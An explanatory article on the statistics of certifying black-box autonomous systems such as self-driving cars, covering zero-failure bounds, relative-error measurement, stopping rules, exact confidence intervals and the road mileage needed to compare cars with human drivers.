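# Statistical confidence in the safety certification of black-box autonomous systems: relative error and rare failures

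## What does it mean to certify a system that cannot be inspected?

Safety certification means showing a regulator or another independent party that a machine is safe enough to use. For a conventional machine, much of the evidence comes from its design. Engineers follow a prescribed development process, check each part against its requirements, and can usually explain why the whole should work. There is less evidence of this kind for a system controlled by machine learning, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows. The assessor has to run the system, count its failures, and infer from the count how often it will fail in future. When failures are rare, this takes a lot of testing, and the result is easy to misread. Self-driving cars are the most studied case.

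### Why a driving system is a black box

For about two decades, developers built self-driving cars as a chain of separate modules that recognised objects, predicted their movements, planned a path, and controlled the steering and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the move from this design to "end-to-end" driving, in which a single neural network turns camera images into steering and acceleration. Tesla's first software of this type was version 12 of Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Developers made the change because a car can meet an effectively unlimited number of situations, and nobody can write a rule for each. But the car's behaviour now depends on numerical weights set in training, and no one can read a driving rule off them.

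A manufacturer can read every weight in a car's neural network and still not know what the car will do at a given junction. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) therefore count a system as a black box if its model is either unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. White-box methods use the system's internals. The most ambitious is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement under every possible input. Researchers have verified properties of small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues judge that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large to verify.

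Researchers are still developing ways to inspect driving models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to re-express the internal activity of a single-camera driving model as a small number of active features. Groups of these features matched the intended route (straight on, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy overall, though only 86.4% for right turns, and turning single features up or down predictably changed the planned braking and curvature. The model could therefore be partly inspected, but it was a small research planner, and finding features that respond to traffic lights does not establish how often a car will run a red light.

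The tester of a system that cannot be inspected can only supply inputs and observe outputs. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) assume that the tester cannot see the system's logic but, in simulation, knows the probabilities of the inputs and can change those probabilities. On a public road the tester has less control, because traffic supplies the inputs.

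### Finding failures and measuring their frequency

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks in testing a black box. Falsification searches for any sequence of events that makes the system violate its requirement. Most-likely failure analysis searches for the most probable such sequence. The third task, failure probability estimation, is to estimate the total probability of failure over all the ways it can happen. Corso and colleagues connect this third task with acceptance and certification.

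Suppose a search discovers that a car brakes too late for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked lorry in low sun. The developer now has something to repair, but the assessor still does not know whether this situation comes up once in a thousand trips or once in a billion, or how many other ways the car could hit someone. Search methods are also prone to settle on one failure, the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives this drawback as a reason for estimating the probability of failure instead. A tester cannot work out how failures are distributed from a single failure. But *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a tester who has worked out the distribution has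 found some failures along the way and can pick out the most probable.

Fixed test scenarios leave a similar gap. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of predefined manoeuvres, like a driving-licence exam, and a separate test that estimates crash frequency in simulated traffic. Neither test requires knowledge of the vehicle's internals, so an outside tester can treat all manufacturers alike. One reason given for the second test is that vehicles built on deep learning may not behave the same way twice, so passing a scenario once does not guarantee passing it again. The paper also cites a finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Because most driving is ordinary too, this does not show that ordinary roads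 are more dangerous per mile, but it does mean that testing only unusual hazards would miss many crashes.

### What the tester counts

Measuring a frequency requires some definitions, and the tester has to fix them before the test begins.

The *failure event* is whatever counts as a failure: a death, an injury, a reportable crash, or any contact. The choice changes the size of the problem because some of these events are much rarer than others. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives figures for American drivers in 2013 that work out to about 71 reported injuries for every death. A car could therefore have driven enough to show an excellent injury record but too little to establish its death rate.

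The *unit of exposure* is what the tester divides by, such as a mile, an hour, a trip or a simulation run.

The *operational distribution* is the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in use. Liu and colleagues define a situation as the starting positions and speeds of all the vehicles, together with everything the surrounding road users do afterwards. The operational distribution differs from the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer means the system to drive. The domain determines which situations may occur, but not how often. For example, two cities can both lie within a car's design domain and differ greatly in how many cyclists the car meets.

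The *failure probability* μ is the chance that one run, drawn from the operational distribution, ends in the failure event. It is written μ = P(X ∈ S), where X is the randomly drawn situation and S is the set of situations in which the system fails. If the same situation can end in either success or failure, μ is the chance of failure in each situation, averaged over the distribution. The *failure rate* λ is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, usually per mile. When failures are rare, μ ≈ λm for a run of m miles. A car that fails once per million miles has a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 on a ten-mile trip.

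Both numbers depend on the software and the conditions it operates in, so the same car has a different μ in another city.

### What a confidence level means

The tester observes only the failures in a finite number of runs, not the failure probability μ itself, so a bad system may do well by luck. The confidence level limits this risk. A procedure has 95% confidence if at least 95% of the statements it produces would be true over many repetitions of the entire test, whatever the value of μ. The confidence level is generally written as 1 − δ, so here δ = 0.05.

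The 95% in a 95% confidence bound is a property of the procedure that produced the bound. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that it describes how often such bounds are correct over many uses in which the assumptions hold, and does not apply to any single bound. It therefore does not justify the claim that *this* car's failure rate has a 95% probability of lying below the stated bound. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call that inference the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and give a counterexample. Take two measurements of some unknown average. If the first is larger than the second, declare that the average lies between minus infinity and infinity; otherwise declare that it lies nowhere. This is a 50% confidence procedure because it is right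 half the time, yet anyone who sees the answer knows whether it is right. No engineer would use such a procedure, but it shows that a confidence level need not be the probability that a particular result is correct.

A large share of the systems certified at 95% confidence can be unsafe. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 designs, of which 900 are slightly worse than the permitted limit and 100 are flawless, and the test passes an unsafe design 5% of the time. About 45 of the unsafe designs pass, along with all 100 flawless ones, so about 31% of the designs certified at 95% confidence are unsafe.

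Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the correct reading of a 95% confidence bound after a test without failures: if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is the probability of the data given a rate, but most people want the probability of a rate given the data. Calculating that requires the Bayesian approach, in which the assessor first states how probable the various failure rates were before the test. Zhao and colleagues note that people base decisions on both kinds of confidence, although the two have radically different meanings. In the imaginary population, the prior information was the proportion of 900 to 100, but nobody can look up the equivalent for a real car.

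### Three kinds of claim

A certificate might contain any of three claims, which correspond to the three questions that Kalra and Paddock put about road testing.

- A *ceiling*: the failure rate is below some threshold T.
- A *measurement*: the failure rate is about λ, within a stated margin, which has to be small relative to λ itself if the number is to be of any use.
- A *comparison*: the failure rate is below that of human drivers.

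An upper bound on the failure rate is the least demanding claim to certify, since a tester can support it without observing any failures. It is also the least informative, because "fewer than three failures per million trips" is true both of a car that fails once in a million trips and of one that fails once in a billion. To tell these cars apart, the tester needs to measure the failure rate, which requires observing failures.

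Comparing a system with humans requires the human rate for the same kind of failure under similar conditions. Kalra and Paddock treat that rate as exactly known, which they acknowledge is the best case. An upper confidence bound on the system's failure rate is then enough to show that the system fails no more often than humans, provided the bound is at or below the human rate. If the human rate is itself an estimate, the comparison must also account for its error.

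### The simplest ceiling: no failures in n runs

Suppose a system completes n runs and never fails. Each run had a probability 1 − μ of ending safely. If the runs are independent, the probability that all of them end safely is (1 − μ) multiplied by itself n times. The larger μ is, the smaller this product. The ceiling is the value of μ at which a clean record would have had a probability of just 5%:

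(1 − μ)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − μ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

For small μ, ln(1 − μ) is very nearly −μ, and so

μ ≈ 2.996 / n ≈ 3/n.

The procedure "after n clean runs, declare that μ is at most 3/n" meets the definition of 95% confidence. The declaration is false only if the true μ is above 3/n, and in that case the tester has less than a 5% chance of getting the n clean runs needed to make it.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, for series of more than 30 patients.

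After 1,000 runs without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3% (the exact solution is 0.299%). A car that crashed on one trip in 334 would be unsellable, yet a thousand clean trips are only just enough to rule out that rate. After 1,000,000 clean runs the bound is about three in a million, or one failure in 334,000 runs. At that rate, a fleet making a million trips a day could still average three failures a day. The bound falls only in proportion to the number of clean runs, so lowering it a thousandfold takes a thousand times as much testing.

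Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra runs than lowering the ceiling substantially. At confidence 1 − δ, the ceiling is ln(1/δ)/n, or about 4.6/n at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% confidence with the same ceiling therefore takes about 54% more runs, while lowering the ceiling tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

The test can also penalize good systems. A car whose true failure probability is a tenth of the ceiling still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in the n runs. After one failure, testers can still set a ceiling, but at 95% confidence it rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

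### What the rule of three assumes

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the runs are *independent*. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 100 situations, each repeated ten times with practically the same outcome. The tester then has about 100 independent results, and the ceiling is 3% instead of 0.3%. Miles driven on the same road in the same rainstorm are not fully independent either.

μ must also stay the same throughout, which requires an *unchanged system*. Zhao and colleagues refer to a "finalised" version of the vehicle but acknowledge that manufacturers typically update their vehicles during road testing. Such updates are routine with end-to-end models. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a cycle in which developers collect difficult cases from the fleet, retrain the network on them and send the new version to the cars. Strictly, every update resets n to zero. Zhao and colleagues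 argue that if a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, catches most of the learned part's errors, the failure rate of the whole system may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different errors and the subsystem may be worse at catching them.

Finally, the runs must be *representative* of the conditions in which the system will operate. If a fifth of all trips take place at night and the tester drives only by day, a thousand runs without a failure put the daytime failure probability below 0.3%, but the night-time probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. The upper bound for all trips together is then 0.8 × 0.003 + 0.2 × 1, or about 20%. The car is very probably not that bad at night, but the evidence for this would have to come from outside the thousand runs.

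Greenland and colleagues add the condition that the analyst must not have chosen to present the result because it looked good. If a developer tests twenty versions of a system, each with a failure probability exactly at the ceiling, there is a 64% chance that at least one produces a clean record.

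## Why must the error be measured relative to the failure rate?

Measurement error is usually stated in the units of the thing measured, as when an opinion poll is accurate to within three percentage points. For a rare failure, such a margin can be worthless. Suppose a car fails on one trip in a million, so that μ = 10⁻⁶, and a regulator asks for an estimate within ±0.001. A tester could meet this requirement by answering "zero" without testing the car. The same answer would meet it for a car that fails a thousand times as often, on one trip in a thousand.

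Tightening the margin helps only if the regulator already knows roughly how small μ is. A margin of ±10⁻⁷ is informative for a car that fails once in a million trips, but "zero" is again an acceptable answer for any car that fails less than once in ten million. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo integration with fixed relative precision*, call the absolute error meaningless when nobody knows the order of magnitude of the quantity, and measure the error as a fraction of the truth instead. For an estimate written μ̂, the criterion is

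P(|μ̂ − μ| > εμ) ≤ δ.

With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the estimate must be within 20% of the true failure probability μ in at least 95% of repeated tests. An estimate of zero is no longer acceptable, because its relative error is 100% however small μ is. A test without failures gives an estimate of zero, so it never measures μ to the required accuracy.

### How many failures a measurement takes

Let a run's output be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The output has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ). The estimate is the average of n independent runs, so its variance is n times smaller. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, puts the chance that a random quantity lands more than a distance t from its mean at no more than its variance divided by t². Setting t = εμ gives

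P(|μ̂ − μ| > εμ) ≤ μ(1 − μ) / (nε²μ²),

and the right-hand side is at most δ if

n ≥ [(1 − μ)/μ] / (δε²).

The quantity in square brackets is the relative variance, the variance of one run divided by μ². Arief and colleagues derive the same condition for any unbiased simulation method and call this ratio the "relative error", which is easy to confuse with ε. For naive Monte Carlo the ratio is very nearly 1/μ, so a failure ten times as rare requires ten times as many runs. With μ = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires 10⁶/(0.05 × 0.04) = 5 × 10⁸ runs. Importance sampling, covered in a later section, is meant to lower the relative variance.

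That is more than the tester really needs. The average of many independent runs approximately follows the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The estimate meets the criterion if 1.96 standard deviations fit inside εμ:

1.96 · √(μ(1 − μ)/n) ≤ εμ

nμ ≥ 1.96² · (1 − μ)/ε² ≈ 3.84/ε².

The left side, nμ, is the expected number of failures, and the right side barely depends on μ. A measurement of given relative precision therefore requires about the same number of failures whether the system fails once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. When failures are rarer, the tester needs more runs to observe that number.

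| Tolerated error (ε) | Expected failures, 95% confidence | Expected failures, 99% confidence | Runs at μ = 10⁻⁶, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 27 | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| ±20% | 96 | 166 | 9.6 × 10⁷ |
| ±10% | 384 | 663 | 3.8 × 10⁸ |
| ±5% | 1,537 | 2,654 | 1.5 × 10⁹ |

Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of failures. Going from 95% to 99% confidence costs only about 73% more.

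For ±20% at μ = 10⁻⁶, the two calculations give 5 × 10⁸ and 9.6 × 10⁷ runs. The first is about five times larger because Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance of the output. Huber (2019) points out in *Robust estimation of the mean with bounded relative standard deviation* that if the tester knows only a bound on the relative variance, no better bound on the error of a simple average is available. The inequality has to cover distributions in which large errors are as common as the variance permits. For the number of failures in n independent runs, however, the probability of a large deviation falls off exponentially. A test of 5 × 10⁸ runs would produce about 500 failures on average, and the chance of a count more than 20% away from that is about 1 in 100,000, whereas Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that it is at most 1 in 20.

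The number of runs required by Chebyshev's inequality grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the error probability, while the number required by the normal approximation grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/δ. The gap therefore widens quickly as the required confidence rises. For an error probability of one in a million, Chebyshev's inequality requires about 42,000 times as many runs as the normal approximation.

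Neither calculation removes the factor of 1/μ, and no sharper inequality would. Arief and colleagues show this directly from the distribution of the number of failures. If n is much smaller than 1/μ, the tester will most likely see no failures, and the estimate is then zero, a relative error of 100%.

### Turning the margin into a pass rule

A regulator often needs a decision more than a number. Suppose a car may go on sale if its failure probability is at most some limit T. If the estimate is too high, the regulator may turn away a safe car. That costs the developer money, and it may cost road users something too, if the car would have driven better than the people it replaced. But only an underestimate can put a car on the road with a certificate it should not have. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, accordingly define a relaxed criterion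 that limits underestimation alone:

P(μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ δ.

Under the pass rule that follows from the relative-error criterion, a car passes if μ̂ ≤ (1 − ε)T. A car that is worse than the limit, with μ > T, can pass only if its estimate is at most (1 − ε)T, which is less than (1 − ε)μ. Under the criterion, an underestimate that large has probability at most δ. With ε = 0.2 and a limit of one failure per million trips, the estimate must be 0.8 per million or lower.

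In this rule, δ is the public's risk, and the margin ε determines how much better than the limit a car must be to have a good chance of passing. A larger ε makes the test shorter but fails more acceptable cars, particularly those near the limit. The table compares three tests for T = 10⁻⁶, with values calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. In each test, a car exactly at the limit passes about 5% of the time.

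| Test | μ = T | μ = 0.8T | μ = T/2 | μ = T/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million runs, no failures allowed | 5% | 9% | 22% | 74% |
| 12 million runs, up to 6 failures (ε = 0.5) | 5% | 16% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 70 million runs, up to 56 failures (ε = 0.2) | 5% | 54% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The three-million-run test, which uses the zero-failure ceiling from the previous section, is enough if the regulator wants only a yes or no and the car is far better than the limit. A car whose failure probability is one hundredth of the limit passes about 97% of the time. Measuring that car's failure probability within ±20% would take 9.6 billion runs, 3,200 times as many, and the extra runs would not change the decision.

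The middle test limits underestimation to a factor of two only for cars at or above the limit, which is all that the pass rule needs. It does not give the same precision for a much safer car. A car with μ = T/10 has a 30% chance of finishing the 12 million runs without a failure, which would make its estimate zero. For 95% confidence that the true failure probability is no more than twice the estimate, the test must be long enough that the car is expected to fail about 12 times, which at T/10 means 120 million runs. Precision to within a factor of two is enough when the result is clearly on one side of the limit. If a car's estimate is a tenth of the limit, doubling it still leaves the car five times better than required. A factor of two is also enough for rough planning, such as deciding whether a fleet will produce one injury a year or a hundred. The longer test is needed when a car's estimate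 is 70% of the limit, or when the developer wants to know whether a software update has made a car 20% worse, because a factor of two is too coarse for either.

The regulator can calculate the number of runs for all three tests from T, which is known in advance. This is possible because the rule only has to protect against cars with μ > T, and such cars fail often enough for the test to detect them.

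### When to stop if the failure rate is unknown

A tester cannot calculate the required number of runs, T, in advance because it depends on μ, the failure rate being measured. According to the table of failure counts, estimating μ to within ±20% takes 96/μ runs. Gajek and colleagues state that no number of runs fixed in advance can satisfy the relative criterion for every possible μ. A hundred million runs are about right for a car that fails once in a million trips. If the car fails once in a billion trips, the same test has a 90% chance of ending without a failure, which gives an estimate of zero. The tester therefore has to use the results to decide when to stop, and some ways of doing this invalidate the stated confidence.

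A developer who has to show that μ is at most T might plan a test of 3/T runs, hoping for no failures. With one failure, the 95% ceiling is 4.74/n, so if one occurs, the developer extends the test to 4.74/T runs, and the car passes if it doesn't fail again. After a second failure the developer extends the test to 6.30/T runs, and after a third to 7.75/T. Each of these four ceilings has 95% confidence if the developer fixes n beforehand. But with these extensions, a car whose failure probability is exactly T has four chances to pass, and it passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer keeps extending the test indefinitely, such a car will eventually pass.

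Stopping a test once the estimated error is small can give an estimate that is far from the truth. Under this rule, the tester computes a confidence interval after every batch of runs and stops when half its width is less than ε times the estimate. The width comes from the same data as the estimate, so the test tends to end when the data happen to understate the true variability. Suppose a fleet operator wants to know the average damage per trip. Nearly every trip costs €1 in wear, but one in 10,000 ends in a crash that costs €100,000, so the true average is about €11. After 100 trips, there is a 99% chance that no crash has happened. In that case every trip has cost the same, the estimated spread is zero, and the operator stops with an estimate of €1, about an eleventh of the true average.

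Wu and Kawai (2025) warn in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* that a relative-precision rule may stop too early if the sample mean is large compared with the sample variance. The interval then contains the true value less often than stated. They also note that the classical proofs apply in the limit as ε shrinks to zero, while a real test has a fixed ε. Bayer, Hoel and colleagues show in *On Non-Asymptotic Optimal Stopping Criteria in Monte Carlo Simulations*, through analysis and numerical examples, that a typical rule based on the sample variance is unreliable. They propose a rule that also uses higher moments of the data, which was more reliable in their examples and required slightly more computation.

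The damage is smaller when each run either passes or fails and failures are rare. After s failures, the estimated half-width of the 95% confidence interval is about 1.96/√s times the estimated failure rate, so a tester who waits for it to fall below 20% of that rate stops at the 97th failure. The equivalent rule for an absolute margin does not work, because the estimated spread is zero before the first failure and the test stops at once.

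### Stopping after a fixed number of failures

Counting failures works because the number of runs it takes scales with 1/μ, where μ is the failure probability. The wait for the next failure averages 1/μ runs, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1/μ. Chance variation averages out over k failures, so the total number of runs has a relative spread of about 1/√k whatever the value of μ. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) uses this property to explain how a method can guarantee a relative error without knowing μ.

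Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross gave the first exact solution in 1995, according to Gajek and colleagues; earlier work had only guaranteed the confidence in the limit of small ε. For pass/fail runs their rule is to continue until the number of failures reaches

1 + (1 + ε) · 4(e − 2) · ln(2/δ)/ε²

and then to divide the failures by the runs. The result is within a fraction ε of μ with probability greater than 1 − δ, for every μ above zero. The guarantee does not depend on a normal approximation, but it is expensive. At 95% confidence the rule takes 319 failures for ±20% and 1,167 for ±10%, about three times as many as the normal approximation suggests.

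In *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, Huber (2013) removed nearly all of this excess with the Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme. It works as follows when applied to a black-box system.

1. Choose ε and δ. Find the smallest whole number k for which a gamma-distributed random number with shape k and rate k − 1 falls outside the interval from 1/(1 + ε) to 1/(1 − ε) with probability at most δ. Standard statistical software can do this. For ±20% at 95% confidence, k = 97.
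2. Set the failure count S and a running total R to zero.
3. Draw a situation from the operational distribution and run the system in it.
4. Draw a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and add it to R.
5. If the system failed, add 1 to S.
6. If S is still below k, go back to step 3.
7. Report μ̂ = (k − 1)/R.

If the random numbers in step 4 are treated as the times between runs, the time between failures follows an exponential distribution with mean exactly 1/μ. The product μR then has the same gamma distribution for every μ, so the distribution of the estimate's relative error doesn't depend on μ either. The tester can therefore find k before the test without guessing μ. The k − 1 in the last step makes the estimate correct on average.

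When failures are rare, the clock has little effect on the estimate, because after 100 million runs R typically differs from the number of runs by only about 0.01%. Suppose the 97th failure comes on run 104,000,000. The estimate is then about 96/104,000,000, or 0.92 failures per million runs. Under the pass rule with ε = 0.2, the car meets a limit of 1.2 per million, because 0.92 is below 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. It does not meet a limit of one per million, because the estimate would have to be no higher than 0.8.

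A ±10% measurement at 95% confidence requires k = 385 failures, close to the 384 from the normal approximation. This agrees with Huber's 2022 table, though the text of the paper gives 388. Here too, raising the confidence takes fairly few additional failures. In the same table, a ±10% measurement takes 661 failures if the permitted error probability is 1%, and 2,380 if it is one in a million.

The rule of Gajek and colleagues requires about 198 failures for ±20% and 751 for ±10%, which is between the other two rules. In return, it covers more cases. It applies to any output between 0 and 1, such as a severity score, and the runs need not be independent, as long as the expected output of each run, given all the earlier ones, is still μ. A car that gets worse during the test violates this condition because its expected output changes. A tester can still use earlier results to choose later situations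 if they reweight the results properly and the reweighted results stay between 0 and 1.

A better stopping rule could not reduce the number of runs by much. For small μ, Gajek and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected number of runs for any method with this guarantee. As ε and δ shrink, the bound approaches 2 ln(1/δ)/(ε²μ), which is also the number of runs their own rule needs. In Huber's 2013 comparison, across eight combinations of μ, ε and δ, his scheme used between 1% and 13% more runs than a tester would need who knew μ in advance and could choose the ideal fixed number. Not knowing μ therefore adds relatively few runs. Testing takes so many runs because failures are rare, and a tester who only draws situations from the operational distribution and counts failures cannot avoid this.

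### What to report after only a few failures

Many tests end with five failures, or even one, and the textbook interval, μ̂ ± 1.96 · √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/n), is then unreliable. A common precaution is to trust the interval only after about 30 observed failures, on the grounds that the expected number, nμ, must then also be near 30 and the normal approximation must be good. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, point out that this reasoning is circular, because inferring about 30 expected failures from 30 observed ones already relies on the same kind of approximation.

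In simulations of several intervals with a failure rate of μ = 10⁻⁶ and a nominal confidence of 95%, the textbook interval contained the true value only 87% of the time when n was large enough for five expected failures. It did so 93% of the time with 30 expected failures and 94.5% of the time with 100.

When five failures are expected, nearly all the intervals that miss the true failure rate err on the dangerous side, making the system look safer than it is. The whole interval lies below the true rate if the tester sees two failures or fewer, which has a probability of about 12.5% under the Poisson distribution. It lies above the true rate only if the tester sees twelve or more, which has a probability of about 0.5%. A regulator who relied on the upper end of the interval would therefore be wrong about one time in eight, instead of the intended one in forty.

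The remedy is the exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution of the failure count directly. Its upper end is the value of μ at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5%. Its lower end is the value at which the probability of seeing the observed number or more is 2.5%. The next table gives the intervals after one million runs, in failures per million.

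| Failures seen | Exact 95% interval | Textbook 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 19.3 to 40.7 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 80.4 to 119.6 |

(With no failures the upper end is 3.7 and not the 3.0 of the rule of three, because a two-sided interval reserves half of the 5% for the other side.)

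Exact intervals are somewhat wider than they need to be. Because failure counts are whole numbers, a 95% interval can't contain the true failure rate exactly 95% of the time, so it is made wide enough to contain it more often. In Bai and Lam's simulation with five expected failures, it did so 98% of the time. They recommend the exact interval when the stated confidence has to be guaranteed. Otherwise they suggest Wilson's interval, an improved version of the normal approximation that came close to 95% in most of their experiments but has no proven guarantee. For a safety certificate, the guarantee seems worth the extra width.

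The correct interval also depends on how the tester decided when to stop. If a tester planned a million runs and saw five failures, the upper end of the exact interval is 11.7 failures per million runs. If the tester planned to stop at the fifth failure, and it came on the millionth run, the upper end is 10.2 per million. A reader given only the numbers of failures and runs can't tell which interval applies. When Bai and Lam simulated tests that stopped at the fifth failure, the exact interval for that plan contained the true failure rate 95.0% of the time.

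If a test stops only after a fixed number of failures, safer systems take longer to test, and the test of a flawless system would never end. The tester can limit the length by choosing a target number of failures and a maximum number of runs beforehand, and stopping at whichever comes first. The result is a measurement of the failure rate if the test reaches the target first; otherwise, the tester reports the exact upper bound for the failures seen so far. This bound keeps its confidence under the combined plan because all possible results still fall into a single order from best to worst. Fewer failures at the maximum is better than more, and reaching the target late is better than reaching it early.

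## How many miles would a road test need?

Aircraft engineers faced this question before car makers did. When computers began to take over flight controls, the usual requirement was a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to verify this by running the software and counting failures. Software that just meets the requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years.

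One failure would not be strong evidence either. If the tester stops at the first failure and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting software that meets the requirement, software that fails ten times as often as the requirement allows still passes about 60% of the time. Waiting for three failures cuts this to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If software has run for t hours without failing, an assessor who had no strong opinion beforehand can give it only an even chance of running another t hours without a failure. To be reasonably sure that it will get through the next billion hours without failing, the assessor would need several billion failure-free hours already, or strong evidence from outside testing.

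Cars have a much easier target than aircraft. American drivers in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 25 miles an hour is about one death in 3.7 million hours. That is about 2,700 times the failure rate permitted in the aircraft example. Road testing therefore looked more promising, and developers presented road-test data to Congress. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a car would have to drive to show that its failure rate is below a given limit, to estimate that rate, and to compare it with the rate for human drivers.

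### A ceiling on the death rate

To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, the car must drive

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. This is the rule of three applied to miles. Kalra and Paddock imagine a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. It covers 21.9 million miles a year and would take about 12.5 years.

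At this confidence level, the test can't be any shorter, and most good cars would fail it. A car twice as safe as human drivers should cause about 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of causing none and passing. For an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be about 13 times as safe.

The requirement rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. The tester has to decide beforehand how many deaths to allow. Allowing one raises the twice-as-safe car's chance of passing, but only from 22% to 31%.

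A lower confidence level shortens the test. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the 275 million miles would fall to 64 million, but a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass half the time.

### A measurement of the death rate

A measurement to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 failures, as derived earlier. If the car's death rate equals the human rate, this means

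n = 96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8.8 billion miles.

The imaginary fleet would need about 400 years to finish the test, and 2,000 cars would still need 20 years. About 96 people would die before the test ended, so no one could finish it before putting the cars into general use.

### Showing that the car is safer than human drivers

Suppose the car's death rate λ really is 20% below the human rate H, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over n miles the car should cause λn deaths, and chance varies this number by a standard deviation of about √(λn). To conclude with 95% confidence that the car is safer, the tester needs a count at least 1.645 standard deviations below Hn, the number that human drivers would have caused. The expected count is that far below when

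Hn − λn = 1.645 · √(λn), or n = λ · [1.645 / (H − λ)]² ≈ 5 billion miles.

Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car would average about 43. By chance, the car's count will be higher than that about half the time, and the tester then cannot conclude that the car is safer even though it is.

The probability that a test detects a real improvement of a given size is its *statistical power*. The five-billion-mile test has a power of 50%. To raise this to 80%, the car's expected count has to lie a further 0.842 standard deviations below the human figure:

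n = λ · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]² ≈ 11.3 billion miles.

The fleet of 100 cars would need 518 years.

The size of the improvement affects the required mileage more than the power does. If the car is only 5% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 215 billion miles. If the car is much safer, the formula gives too few miles, because it uses a normal approximation that is inaccurate when the expected number of deaths is small. For a car with a death rate 80% below the human rate, the formula gives 177 million miles, but even a test with no deaths needs 275 million. The next table compares the formula with an exact calculation from the Poisson distribution, for 95% confidence and at least 80% power.

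| Car's death rate compared with human drivers | Kalra and Paddock's formula | Exact calculation | Deaths allowed in the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% lower | 215 billion miles | 222 billion miles | about 2,340 |
| 20% lower | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | about 120 |
| 50% lower | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% lower | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% lower | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

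The correction strengthens Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that a fleet of 100 cars could not show an improvement of 5% to 90% in the death rate within a practical time. Their formula gives about three years of driving for the car in the last row, but the exact figure is twenty years.

They also mention non-inferiority tests, which can require fewer miles. A regulator could accept cars shown to be at most slightly worse than human drivers, expecting that they are really better. If the regulator tolerates a death rate up to 10% above the human rate and the car's rate is really 20% below it, the same formula gives about 5 billion miles at 80% power instead of 11.3 billion.

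### Injuries, crashes and the latest death rate

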